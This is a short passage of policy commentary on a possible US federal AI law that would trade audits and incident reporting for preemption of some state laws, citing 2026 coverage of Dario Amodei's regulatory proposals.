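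*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity* (Londono, 2026) argues that the threat of a veto could produce a sensible, light-touch law. Amodei's stricter plan will probably struggle. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

The most plausible compromise may be a federal law that requires audits and incident reports nationally in return for overriding some state laws. If it let independent verifiers judge whether a company's safeguards were adequate, it would go further than any of the three states' laws. But if it replaced the Illinois audits with a weaker check, companies could have fewer binding duties in 2028 than they would without one.
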